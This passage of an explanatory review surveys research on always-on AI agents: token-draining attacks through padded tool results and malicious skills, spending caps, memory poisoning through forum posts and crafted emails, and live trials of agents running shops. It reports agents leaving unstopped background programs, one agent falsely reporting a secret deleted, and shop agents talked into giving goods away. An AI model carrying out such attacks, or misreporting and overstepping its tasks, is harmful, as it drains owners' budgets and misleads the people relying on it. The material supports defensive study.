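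The attack worked and the agent still gave a correct answer in 76 to 96 percent of queries, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Two models trained to judge whether a transcript is safe flagged fewer than 3 percent of the attacks, probably because the agent's behavior was wasteful but not obviously harmful. An owner who checks only the finished work would be even less likely to notice.

Zhou and colleagues ran the six models on their own processors, so they could measure effects that don't appear on an API bill. Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560, and other work on the same machines slowed to roughly half its usual speed. A company that hosts its own model might first notice the attack as a slow service. The experiment used a simulator with simple tasks and prepared tool results, so the figures may be quite different for a working agent.

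In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) tried a similar attack on a full installation of OpenClaw with paid access to commercial models. They hid the pointless procedure in a skill, an add-on that gives the agent instructions for a particular kind of task. The current version of their paper reports that the attack used 2.74 to 16.4 times as many input tokens as an ordinary request. Zhang and colleagues quote an earlier version, which reported 6 to 7 times.

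The lower ratios partly reflect a larger baseline. A working OpenClaw agent sends the model its system prompt, its tool descriptions and an entry for each installed skill, so even an ordinary request used between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens, depending on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the heaviest attack raised the cost of a request from 2 cents to 29 cents, nearly 15 times the baseline. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it raised the cost from 19 cents to $1.01, about 5 times the baseline. Despite the lower ratio, the attack added about three times as much to the bill with Claude as with Gemini, and the Claude session also failed to produce the answer.

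Some models wrote a short script to produce the long text that the skill required, instead of writing it out themselves as the attackers intended. This kept their output small, but they still had to read the growing history at every step. A more capable model may therefore avoid only some of the waste.

These ratios use different tokens and different baselines:

| Experiment | What the ratio counts | What it is compared with | Highest ratio |
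|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, main experiment | All input in a session | The first call of that session | 14,293 |
| Zhang and colleagues, matched tasks | Cost after cache discounts | A harmless session with the same steps | 1.3 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output per query | The same queries with an honest tool | 658 |
| Dong and Lu | All input for a request | An ordinary request to the same model | 16.4 |

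An operator can judge the danger of an attack much better from the extra cost of each run and the number of runs than from its ratio. The attack with the ratio of 14,293 is not necessarily about 20 times as dangerous as the one with 658.

Dong and Lu's experiment comes closest to testing an always-on agent, but they used a local installation and switched off heartbeats and other scheduled triggers to limit their own bill. They point out that a user may see no sign of a scheduled run at the time, although the logs and usage records would still show the extra activity.

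### Other resources an agent can use up

An agent can also use up the resources of the machine it runs on. AgentDoS, a tool that Luo and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, searches for flaws that allow this. It runs an agent with many varied inputs to see which ones cause trouble, a method called fuzzing, and uses information from inside the program to steer the search towards suspicious code. Zhang and colleagues report that it found 36 such flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents.

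Such flaws matter more when an agent runs for months, because small leftovers accumulate. If the studio's agent saved 100 mebibytes of attachments a day and never deleted them, it would fill the five gibibytes of disk that Anthropic suggests in about 51 days. A spending cap wouldn't detect this, since the agent might use no more tokens than usual. Once the disk was full, the agent might be unable to save its notes or record new events, and the owner could assume there was nothing to report.

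### How a spending cap works

Either the agent's operator or the model's provider can enforce a spending cap, and the cap can check the budget before or after each call. To see the difference, suppose an agent has spent $9.50 of its $10 budget. Its next call will read 400,000 tokens, which costs $2 at an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens.

If the harness checks spending after each call, it sends the request because the agent is still under budget. It then multiplies the number of tokens reported in the provider's reply by the price, updates the total to at least $11.50, and refuses further calls. The agent is now at least $1.50 over budget. If the agent makes its calls one at a time, the excess is never more than the cost of one call, but one call can be expensive in a long session.

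A harness that checks before each call first works out the most the call could cost. It counts the tokens it is about to send, adds the longest answer it will accept, and applies the price. If the result is more than the remaining budget, it refuses the call. Otherwise it reserves that amount, makes the call, and returns the unused part to the budget when the provider reports actual usage. In the example, it would refuse the $2 call and leave 50 cents unspent.

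A provider can enforce a cap on its own servers by rejecting requests once an account or project has reached its limit. Neither a bug in the harness nor a thief with a copy of the key can get around this. Khan considers such caps stronger than anything in the customer's own code. But they can't divide a budget among several agents in one session or add up what an agent spends with different providers. And if a cap relied on billing data that lagged by a day, as AWS data can, an agent could keep spending for a day after reaching its limit.

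Many providers let a developer set a limit on the length of each answer, and this limit is easy to confuse with a spending cap. Khan's paper describes OpenAI's setting as a limit on one call in some places and on a whole session in others. An agent limited to 1,000 tokens per answer can still request 10,000 answers.

### A simple counter and a shared budget

Khan tested several kinds of cap on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a budget of two cents. Five existing caps went over budget in all 30 trials. Three of them, from the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limited steps and didn't track spending. In a related test with a smaller budget, one such limit let an agent overshoot its budget by about 14 times the budget. The other two caps did track spending, but only after each call.

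Khan's own software checks spending before each call and never exceeded the limit. A four-line Python counter using the same cost estimates did just as well. For a single agent, then, checking before the call matters much more than how sophisticated the software is.

The 30 trials are weaker evidence than they seem. Khan set the models to give nearly the same answer every time, so the trials come close to being one trial repeated 30 times. Khan's software also stayed within budget and didn't wrongly refuse any calls in 160 other trials that varied more, which is better evidence that the result is reliable.

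A simple counter can fail when agents share a budget. Khan started three agents at the same moment on one budget. The real amounts were fractions of a cent, so the table multiplies them by 100,000. On that scale, each agent estimated its call would cost $31, and the call actually cost $23.

| How the agents shared the budget | Budget | Agents allowed to run | Total spent | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
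| One counter, no coordination | $60 | 3 | $69 | 30 of 30 |
| One counter that only one agent can use at a time | $60 | 1 | $23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget divided equally in advance | $60 | 0 | $0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget divided equally in advance | $100 | 3 | $69 | 0 of 30 |

Without coordination, all three agents saw $60 on the counter and went ahead before any had recorded its spending. Letting only one agent at a time check the counter and reserve money prevented this. The same fault caused the overruns from delegation in Khan's catalogue.

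Khan's software instead catches the mistake before the program runs. It is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject code that uses the same value twice, so a developer who tries to give one budget to two agents gets an error. This is useful in a large team, where somebody will eventually forget the coordination step, but a correctly written counter in any language gives the same protection.

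The table also shows that a safe limit can leave part of a budget unused. Two calls at $23 would have fitted into $60, but the coordinated counter allowed only one because it had to reserve $31 for each. Splitting the budget into $20 shares prevented any work.

### Stopping an attack early

A cap on total spending works only once most of the money is gone. Zhang and colleagues tested four limits that the harness checks before it sends anything back to the model, some of which should notice an attack sooner. These were their moderate settings:

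| What the harness limits | Moderate setting |
|---|---|
| Text sent to the model | 20,000 tokens per call and 50,000 per session |
| Growth from one call to the next | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first call if the growth is above 2,000 tokens |
| Tool use | Five rounds in a row, three calls per round and 15 calls in total |
| Cost | $0.10 per session |

The researchers replayed recordings of 41 attacks against strict, moderate and relaxed versions of these limits, and each version stopped all 41. The growth limit contributed most, and without it several attacks got through two to four more calls. This makes sense because a padded result suddenly enlarges the context long before it causes a large bill.

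A recording can't adapt to a defence, so the researchers also built seven sequences, most of them designed to avoid the growth limit. With the moderate settings, the other limits stopped those, and none of the seven cost more than about 11 cents before it was stopped. Of 25 live attacks, the limits stopped 23 and the model provider's own size limit stopped the other two. The evidence that the limits contain these particular attacks is quite strong, but it is weaker for an attacker who studies the limits and adjusts to them during a session.

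*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) takes a stricter approach. Before the agent starts, the operator divides its task into steps, and each step gets one token budget based on how many tokens similar harmless work used. Retrying the step, or restarting or renaming the agent, doesn't increase that budget.

A gateway, a program that every model and tool request must pass through, enforces the budgets in four stages:

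1. It reserves enough tokens for the largest possible cost of the call.
2. It records that it is about to make the call, then sends the request.
3. It deducts the actual usage and returns the rest of the reservation.
4. It checks the result before passing it to the agent.

If the connection fails after the gateway sends the request, the gateway keeps the tokens reserved and doesn't blindly repeat the call. This would be especially useful for an unattended agent that crashes at night, when nobody is there to check whether the call went through.

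The gateway also checks the business records directly to confirm that a step is finished, for example that an order has really changed, instead of relying on the agent's report. If a step runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the agent can try to recover using a separate reserve of 10 percent of the total budget, with at most three attempts for the whole task.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 127 simulated customer-service tasks, including airline bookings and telephone accounts. They compared it with an agent that had the same plan but none of these budgets. The table gives the results for the model Qwen3.8-Flash at the highest intensity of each attack.

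| Attack | Tokens without budgets | Tokens with budgets | Tasks completed without budgets | Tasks completed with budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | 76.9% fewer | – | 3 points lower |
| Repeated padding that stays in the context | 274,700 | 22.5% fewer | 57% | 43% |
| False timeout errors | 218,300 | 5.1% fewer | 43% | 48% |

The budgets worked best against a single huge result, which is also the easiest attack to recognise. Against repeated padding, they saved less than a quarter of the tokens, and the agent completed noticeably fewer tasks. With a DeepSeek model, the largest saving was similar, at about 74 percent. Without an attack, the budgets had almost no effect on either model's token use or the share of tasks it completed.

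The result for timeout errors is weak evidence about the endless retry loops in Khan's catalogue. The researchers injected at most four errors into each task and ended every trial after 35 minutes. Even the agent without budgets used only 22 percent more tokens than usual. A tool that stays broken all weekend would give an agent far more opportunities to waste money, and a fixed budget for each step would probably save much more.

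This system would be hard to use for everything an always-on agent does. The studio could define the steps of an ordinary invoice and check each one in the billing software, but it couldn't do the same for an unexpected email.

### Money reserved but not spent

A check before each call is only safe if it estimates the cost high enough, but a cautious estimate reserves money that the call doesn't use. Khan's default method reserved an average of about six times the actual cost. At that ratio, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each spends $500 but may have to keep $3,000 available. This matters mainly if the company pays the provider in advance instead of being billed afterwards.

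Asking the provider to count the tokens before each call brings the reservation close to the real cost. In Khan's tests, this added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. The delay might annoy a person waiting for a chatbot to reply, but it is usually acceptable when an agent runs unattended, so this more accurate method may suit unattended agents better than chatbots.

An estimate can also be too low. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the provider charges for this text even if it doesn't show all of it. Khan warns that a limit on the length of the answer may not cover these hidden tokens, and the harness may then approve a call that costs far more than expected. Some early estimates were wrong by a factor of about ten. This depends on how the provider defines its limit, so operators should test it with the model they use. For these models, Khan recommends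 using the provider's own controls on reasoning, with a budget in the harness as a backup.

The harness also relies on the provider to report each call's usage accurately. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported only half of the real usage. Two-thirds of them went over budget, and the average overrun across all the sessions was about 14 percent. When the provider reported a fifth of the usage, every session went over, by an average of 138 percent. The harness did not detect these overruns because its own total stayed within budget. Comparing that total with the real bill after every three calls reduced the average overrun to 23 percent, but this requires billing data that is available almost immediately.

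### Legitimate work cut off

In a live test of Zhang and colleagues' limits, agents completed all 20 harmless four-step tasks. The sample is small, and this result would still be fairly likely if the limits interrupted one harmless task in twenty. In a larger test, the growth limit alone interrupted only 2 of 1,050 harmless sessions, but those sessions lasted at most eight rounds and used simulated tools.

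The moderate limit on tool use interrupted all 60 of the longer harmless tasks, which needed 8 to 12 steps, at the sixth round. The researchers then changed the rule to allow more rounds as long as the context wasn't growing suspiciously fast. The new rule interrupted none of the 60, but they had used those same tasks to design it. The separate 10-cent cost limit still stopped seven.

Even the 10-cent limit would be too tight for some ordinary agents. In Dong and Lu's experiment, an OpenClaw request with Claude cost 19 cents at list prices without any attack. The relaxed limit of 50 cents would have allowed that request, but it would also have let an attacker spend more. An operator has to measure normal use before choosing a limit.

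A low spending limit can increase the cost per completed task if it stops agents when they are nearly finished. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave agents 24 tasks with ten milestones each. With a fixed limit of 10 cents, the agents completed 13 tasks, and the limit stopped nine others after nine milestones. With a limit that could rise to 16 cents once the harness had verified enough progress, they completed 22. The flexible limit raised the average cost of a session from 9.9 cents to 11.3, but it reduced total spending per completed task from about 18 cents to 12.

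The experiment doesn't show whether checking for progress helped, because raising the fixed limit to 16 cents might have worked just as well. The order of the trials and differences in caching may also have affected the result. Still, an owner who sets a very low limit to save money could end up paying for a lot of nearly finished work.

Letting an interrupted agent recover can avoid some of this waste. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agents with the recovery reserve completed 55 to 64 percent of attacked tasks, depending on the attack, compared with 21 to 31 percent without it. Simply cutting an agent off may protect the budget, but it can also give an attacker an easy way to stop its work.

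### Limits for an agent that keeps waking up

The limits in these experiments apply to one session or one task. An always-on agent keeps starting new sessions, and each may come with a new budget. If each of 48 daily heartbeats starts a session with a 10-cent limit, the agent can still spend $4.80 a day, or about $1,750 a year. An attacker may well use all of it. When Zhou and colleagues capped the tokens in each session, the attack usually still worked and used as much of the allowance as possible.

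The operator therefore also needs a daily or monthly limit that covers all the agent's sessions, and someone has to build it. Zhang and colleagues reported the problem of padded results to the maintainers of a widely used software kit for connecting agents to tools. The maintainers closed the report, replying that the application running the agent is responsible for limiting what goes back to the model.

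A daily limit also means that an attacker who uses up the studio's budget by nine in the morning can stop its agent from answering clients for the rest of the day. The studio would probably prefer that to spending $18,900 over a weekend, since the owner can still write invoices herself. A company that relies on its agent for urgent requests might keep a separate budget for them, so that a padded web page in one task can't use up the money for all the others.

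## Experiments and live trials with agents left running

Every session in the billing experiments started clean, so a bad tool result could do no harm after its session ended. An always-on agent keeps its notes for months, and sometimes its transcript too, so something it reads one night can change the advice it gives the following week.

Suppose the design studio's agent checks a designers' forum during its heartbeats and one night reads that a certain font is free for commercial use. A week later, the studio's owner asks which font to put on a client's packaging, and the agent suggests that font. If the post was wrong, the font's owner may complain to the client, and nobody at the studio will know where the advice came from.

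### False information read in the background

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this can happen in OpenClaw. The version tested, from January 24, 2026, ran each heartbeat in the same session as the user's conversation, which made it easy for the agent to bring up something it had found. But the chat window hid the heartbeat's instructions and tool calls by default, and OpenClaw also suppressed the agent's reply if it had nothing to report. In that case the user saw nothing, but what the agent had read overnight was still in the model's context when the user next asked a question.

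To expose agents to false claims on a social network, the researchers built MissClaw, a private replica of Moltbook, a site like Reddit where the members are AI agents. They built it from Moltbook's open-source code because planting false posts on Moltbook itself would have exposed other people's agents to them. They gave five OpenClaw agents different personalities, from bold to sceptical, and ran them all on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Of the nine false posts, three recommended software versions with known security holes, three promoted fictional financial services with a hidden flaw, and three cited academic papers that don't exist. None of the posts told the agents to do anything, so they were ordinary misinformation rather than prompt injection.

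In the first test, the agent read a post during a heartbeat and then immediately received a related task in the same session. The researchers varied whether a moderator had written the post and whether the comments under it agreed. Agreement in the comments had the larger effect, and anyone with several accounts can fake that agreement. With both signals present, the bold agent acted on the false information in 61 percent of runs, averaged over the three kinds of task. This is the paper's main figure for short-term influence. The average for all five agents was about 47 percent, and the sceptical agent's rate was 17 percent.

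Web search didn't reliably help. On the financial tasks, the bold agent's rate rose from 67 to 92 percent when it could search, though each figure appears to be based on only 12 runs.

The second test checked whether the false information would last. After the heartbeat, the agent did unrelated work, and the user asked it to save its notes. The researchers then started a fresh session and gave the agent the related task. The third test was the same except that the agent browsed a feed in which only one post in 20 was false, and OpenClaw trimmed old material from the context as usual. The table gives the results without web search.

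| How the user asked the agent to save notes | One false post: saved | One false post: later advice affected | One in 20 false: saved | One in 20 false: later advice affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Direct instruction | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Request to review the whole session | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

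The often-quoted peaks of 91 and 76 percent come from the strongest request and a heartbeat that sent the agent straight to the false post. The 18 percent in the last column probably better reflects ordinary browsing, and web search reduced it to 11 percent. Each figure in the table appears to be based on 45 runs, so the drop from 18 to 13 percent in the fourth column could easily be due to chance.

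Nothing false reached the agent's persistent memory unless the user asked it to save something. However, some agents save notes without being asked. OpenClaw can do so before it compacts a long conversation, and CoPaw, a related program, writes to memory more readily. The zeros in the first row may not hold for such agents.

OpenClaw's developers have since updated the software to remove heartbeats from the transcript when they find nothing to report, a change proposed on February 16. These are the heartbeats the user is least likely to know about. But heartbeats still share a session with the conversation, so the agent can still pick up something in the background and use it in a reply. Removing a heartbeat also doesn't delete a false note that the agent has already saved. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest running heartbeats in a separate session, recording where each note came from, and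 making background activity easier to see. They didn't test these remedies or the updated software.

Running each heartbeat in a separate session would also be cheaper, because the transcript wouldn't keep growing. However, a heartbeat could still write a false note that every later session would load.

The experiment has other limits. A copy of Haiku 4.5 also graded the answers, though the researchers checked a sample by hand. The agents saw the false posts only during heartbeats, so the results don't show whether they would have been more careful with a user present. Still, the experiment shows that false information can get from a background run into later advice without the user having seen it.

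### An email that changes the agent's memory

In July 2026, the same team then tested deliberate attacks. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent agents a single malicious email among ordinary ones. The attack counted as a success only if the agent saved a false memory, told the user nothing that revealed it, and acted on it in a later session.

The attack succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 against an agent built with Anthropic's kit and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also worked against Hermes Agent and NanoClaw, and with more than one way of storing memories. Several kinds of defence failed to stop it reliably. The researchers trained a model specifically to write the attack emails, so these are success rates for a skilled attacker. An ordinary inbox would contain far fewer emails this well crafted, and perhaps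 none.

The attack worked on several products, which suggests that the cause is their shared design, in which an agent reads strangers' messages and edits its own notes. Changing OpenClaw's heartbeats alone wouldn't fix it. NanoClaw runs its agents in containers, which protect the machine but don't prevent or correct false notes inside them.

The user is unlikely to notice, because the software controls whether she gets a notification from a background run, and the chat doesn't show changes to the memory files. Even if the notes were as readable as Baeke's wiki, an owner would have a lot of pages to check after several months.

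### Agents of Chaos

These experiments can identify a cause because the researchers changed one thing at a time. *ZoneClaw* (2026), an experiment on protecting OpenClaw's memory, separates causes even more strictly by restarting the agent in a new container after it has read the harmful material. Only the agent's saved files carry over to the next task.

Controlled experiments test only the failures that somebody thought of, and they are usually short. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) limits a research agent to 96 model decisions per episode in its main study. An agent with a heartbeat every half hour would reach that limit in two days, even if it made only one decision per heartbeat.

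In a live trial, researchers leave agents running in more ordinary conditions and see what goes wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in February 2026 of six OpenClaw agents on rented cloud machines. Each agent ran around the clock and had 20 gigabytes of storage. The agents had email accounts, talked to people and to one another on the chat service Discord, and could run any command on their machines. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with them, some politely and some trying to break them.

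The agents could also edit the files that held their memories and instructions. *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), the project's analysis of its logs, counts 707 file edits by three agents in 335 sessions over 22 days, or about two per session. An owner who approved the instructions on the first day might have had quite a different agent three weeks later.

One researcher tried four times to get agents stuck in a loop:

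| What the researcher asked for | How long the activity lasted | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Watch some files until they stop changing | About 3 minutes | Nothing |
| Write the time into a file and check that it stays current | No end | Two background programs |
| Compare notes with another agent | About 6 minutes | Nothing |
| Reply whenever the other agent posts a message | About an hour | A scheduled job that kept looking for messages |

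The last of these became well known for a duration that Shapira and colleagues have since corrected. In the first version of their paper, the two agents, Ash and Flux, had been exchanging messages for at least nine days and had used about 60,000 tokens. In the revised version, the exchange lasted about one hour on February 8, after which the agents shut down the scheduled jobs that had kept it going.

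An earlier, accidental exchange gave the researchers the idea for this one. An owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and took Flux down. The researchers later found that a person had kept prompting the agents every few messages, so it hadn't been an endless loop.

At the illustrative price of $5 per million, the 60,000 tokens would cost only 30 cents. The count almost certainly leaves out the context that the harness sent again with each message, because a single ordinary OpenClaw request in Dong and Lu's experiment used 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens. The revised account of the case gives no token figure. Ash and Flux did design an unrequested system for coordinating their work, so the exchange shows that two agents can keep each other busy with very little encouragement, but it isn't evidence for the $47,000 loop.

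### Programs that nobody stopped

The second attempt in the table is more worrying than the long conversation. The researcher had asked Ash to put a timestamp in a file and monitor whether it went stale. Ash wrote two small programs, one to update the file and one to monitor it, started both in the background, and said the setup was complete. Neither program had a stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to shut down later, but it left both programs running and offered to build a larger version.

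This kind of background program doesn't call a model, so a token limit would never stop it. It could keep running while the agent is inactive. Two such programs may use very few computing resources, but an agent that starts a couple every week and leaves them running will gradually slow its machine down, and the owner may not know why.

In another case, storage ran out. A researcher who didn't own the agents asked two of them to remember all their conversations with her, and each started a file that grew with every message. She then sent a series of emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes. After the tenth, the email server stopped working, and neither agent had warned its owner.

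Ten such emails come to about 100 megabytes, or half a percent of each agent's 20 gigabytes of disk space, so the disk was nowhere near full when the mail failed. An operator who monitors only disk space can therefore miss a much smaller limit elsewhere. A design studio, whose clients often send large image files, could receive ten such attachments in a normal morning.

Some failures involved no attacker or trick. An owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept replying to messages it had already answered because the instruction didn't specify when a message was finished. The owner first asked the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies and eventually restricted it to unread messages. That restriction is sensible, but if an owner opens a client's email on her phone before the agent checks the inbox, the agent will no longer count it as unread and may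 never answer it.

In another case, a researcher told Ash a secret by email and then pressed it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with her approval it reset its whole email setup. It then reported that the secret was gone, but it had only cut itself off from its mail, and its owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. If this had happened overnight, the owner would have found a report of success in the morning, while the agent could no longer receive email.

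These agents ran around the clock, but with much more human involvement than that suggests. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely scheduled work for themselves unless someone told them to. Heartbeats and scheduled jobs also failed often until an upgrade on February 10. The trial is therefore better evidence about agents that strangers can reach at any hour than about agents left entirely alone.

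The test was also harsh because the researchers gave strangers direct access to the agents and removed restrictions on tools, both against OpenClaw's security advice. Shapira and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate how often failures happen. One example is enough to prove that an agent can leave programs running indefinitely, but the number of examples in this trial mostly reflects how hard 20 people looked for them.

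### Agents that slow down or do nothing

An agent left alone can run up runaway bills by doing too much, but it can also do too little. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes coding agents that ran for tens of hours with no task except, in some experiments, a general goal. The agents often declared themselves finished, so the software automatically told them to carry on. Even then, they became less active after a few hours and often fell into loops of idling.

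The harness already summarised old messages when the transcript grew too long, but this didn't solve the problem. Restarting the session every hour helped. Five minutes before each restart, the software prompted the agent to update its memory files, and the next session continued from those.

*KAPPA* (2026), a system that checks proofs in statistics papers, also splits long jobs into short sessions, but does so to save money. Each session handles at most three results and passes its progress to the next through stored records. The whole job stops when every result has a verdict or a recorded reason for lacking one, or when a session makes no progress. The second condition would stop many retry loops, because they repeat the same step without making progress.

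Short sessions can therefore keep an agent active as well as save money, but they also make it depend more on its notes. If the agent restarts every hour, it can read a false note from one night in 24 sessions the next day.

An agent can also be inactive while its records suggest that everything is fine. The blog post *The Container That Forgot to Stop* describes a personal agent that ran in a container on a laptop and woke every ten minutes. Around March 5, the subscription for its model expired. The timer kept waking the agent, but the provider kept rejecting its requests. When the owner looked two days later, the status file still described progress as continuous because nothing had updated it since before the subscription lapsed.

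At that rate the timer would have started about 288 useless heartbeats in two days. They probably cost nothing, and this was one person's hobby project on a laptop. But the same thing could happen to a cloud agent whose owner's card has expired, and its work wouldn't get done. At the studio, two days without a message from the agent would look the same whether it had stopped working or had found no problems.

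### Agents in charge of a business

The longest public trials have put agents in charge of shops. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money and had an identity crisis. Employees also talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value.

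The first phase used a model that is now very old. In a second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius software for keeping customer records, and added shops in New York and London and a second machine in San Francisco. Anthropic found that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. According to The Decoder, people could still manipulate the agent, and it ran into legal problems.

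The improvement is real, but it is hard to tell what caused it because Anthropic changed the models, tools and locations in the same period and kept adjusting the system throughout. A controlled experiment would have added the customer records to one shop and left another unchanged. It's also unclear how well the results apply outside Anthropic, since the customers were mostly colleagues who knew they were part of an experiment.

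Andon Labs also set up an AI-run vending machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that the staff persuaded the agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. The agent had the authority to set prices, and the journalists argued with it until it set them to zero, without needing to steal a password. A rule in the payment software that blocked any sale below cost would have prevented most of this, however persuasive the customers were.

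In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to full-sized businesses. It gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority to run a café in Stockholm, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a successful first two weeks. A shop in San Francisco did much worse. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarises an SFGATE reporter's visit, says that in September the shop had no customers, nothing useful on sale and mounting losses. Neither case is strong evidence about agents in general, because publicity about the AI manager may have helped the café, and plenty of shops with human managers also fail.

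The newest trial is larger and comes closer to leaving agents alone. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three leading models each invented and ran five real online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started on November 30 with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a website, and that no human was allowed to help. The agents had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours, and they couldn't send unsolicited messages to potential customers.

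All 15 lost money:

| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

The model with the smallest losses sold nothing. Faisal reports that it spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service. Profit over 77 hours is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent runs a business, because an agent can rank well by doing very little. Similarly, an agent at the studio would make no invoicing errors if it never sent an invoice.

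The ranking is also fragile because there were only five businesses per model. One business, which sold same-day funeral programmes, accounts for half of Claude's total loss. Without it, Claude's average loss would fall to about $128.

The trial is fairly encouraging about runaway costs. The businesses lost a total of $2,742, or about $2.40 an hour each, and none came close to losing its whole $1,000. At that rate, the average business would have run out of money after about 17 days. The $1,000 would then have capped its spending, unless someone had set the account to refill automatically, as the Maxio agent's owner did. No business reached that limit, so the trial didn't test what an agent does when the money runs out. It might close the business neatly, or it might leave customers waiting for orders it can no longer afford to deliver.

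### Deciding beforehand what the agent may do

The agents in these businesses could spend their money on almost anything, but other trials have restricted an agent's actions before leaving it alone. One involved GenericAgent, a compact agent program from a Chinese research lab, which can start work by itself when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. During one overnight session, its policy allowed it to inspect the computer, write reports, create tools and do reversible maintenance, but not to make payments, publish anything or make destructive changes to the system.

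The agent chose its own tasks and worked through at least 15 rounds. At 3 a.m. it found a stock-trading program occupying 939 network ports and 509 megabytes of memory. It reviewed the programs that start automatically, wrote three small monitoring tools, and found two known security flaws in an installed software package. It also noticed that it had been naming its own history files inconsistently and corrected this. Its developers report that it stayed within the policy all night.

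An owner would hope for this result, but the developers picked this session from more than 500 to show what the program can do. It ran on a user's own computer, not in the cloud. It is also unclear from the account whether the software would have blocked a forbidden action. If the policy was only part of the agent's instructions, the good result depended on the agent following them, and Yue's OpenClaw agent stopped following her instructions when a summary left them out.

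*KAPPA* enforces its restrictions in software. A permission file allows the project's own scripts and refuses everything else, including internet access and changes to the paper under review. A separate check examines every command and attempted file write. For example, an agent that reviews a proof can't edit it.

If a strict list like this accidentally leaves out a harmless command, an unattended agent can't ask for permission and may waste the night trying to work around the refusal. KAPPA counts the refusals after each session and stops the job if the software blocked commands it should have allowed. The owner loses some working time, but in the morning she finds a stopped job and the reason for it instead of a large bill.

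*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) applies a similar idea to an automated laboratory. A scientist approves a series of measurements once, including the aim, method, samples and budget. The agent can then submit samples, analyse the results and repeat failed measurements without asking again. It can't use a sample outside the approved set, exceed the budget, delete records or alter the history of its own actions. An emergency stop freezes the agent's future wake-ups as well as its current work, because the next timer could otherwise start it again.

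This resembles the "flight plans" that NIST suggests as a remedy for endless approval requests. It suits a laboratory because the scientist knows in advance which samples she wants to measure.

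## Measurements and surveys of deployed agents

The automated laboratory's software limits its agent to a budget that a scientist approved. Zhang and colleagues read a random sample of ordinary agent software to learn whether it contains similar limits, as part of the same study as their denial-of-wallet experiments.

### Limits in the code of tool servers

Researchers examined tool servers, the programs through which an agent reaches a mailbox, a database or a search engine. All the servers used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers searched 3,830 public code repositories for the four kinds of limit they had tested elsewhere: limits on the amount of text, its growth, the rounds of tool use, and the cost. They found a working limit in 1.9 percent of the repositories.

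That search usually covered only one file per repository, so the researchers also drew 100 repositories at random and read all the code in the 95 that were still public. Seventeen of these, or 18 percent, had at least one safeguard they could verify. One repository limited cost, and none combined all four kinds of safeguard. The quick search had missed 16 of the 17, so the 1.9 percent figure is not a reliable estimate.

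With a sample of 95, the true share with any safeguard probably lies between 12 and 27 percent, and the share that limits cost could be as high as 6 percent. Each repository also counts equally, whether it is an abandoned weekend project or a server that thousands of people use.

A bigger problem is that source code doesn't show every limit. An operator may set one when installing the server, in the harness, or in an account with the model provider. Zhang and colleagues themselves argue that the harness is the right place to control what goes back to the model. Their audit therefore shows that someone who connects a public tool server to an always-on agent usually can't rely on that server to limit the agent, but not that 82 percent of agents run without limits.

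### Agents that strangers can find

Several security companies scan the public internet by sending requests to many addresses and recording what answers. OpenClaw's control panel, the web page from which an owner directs the agent, is easy to find this way because it has a recognisable title. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 such panels on January 31, 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. At least 30 percent appeared to be on Alibaba's cloud, and therefore on rented machines rather than personal laptops, though Censys cautions that it may see that network better than others.

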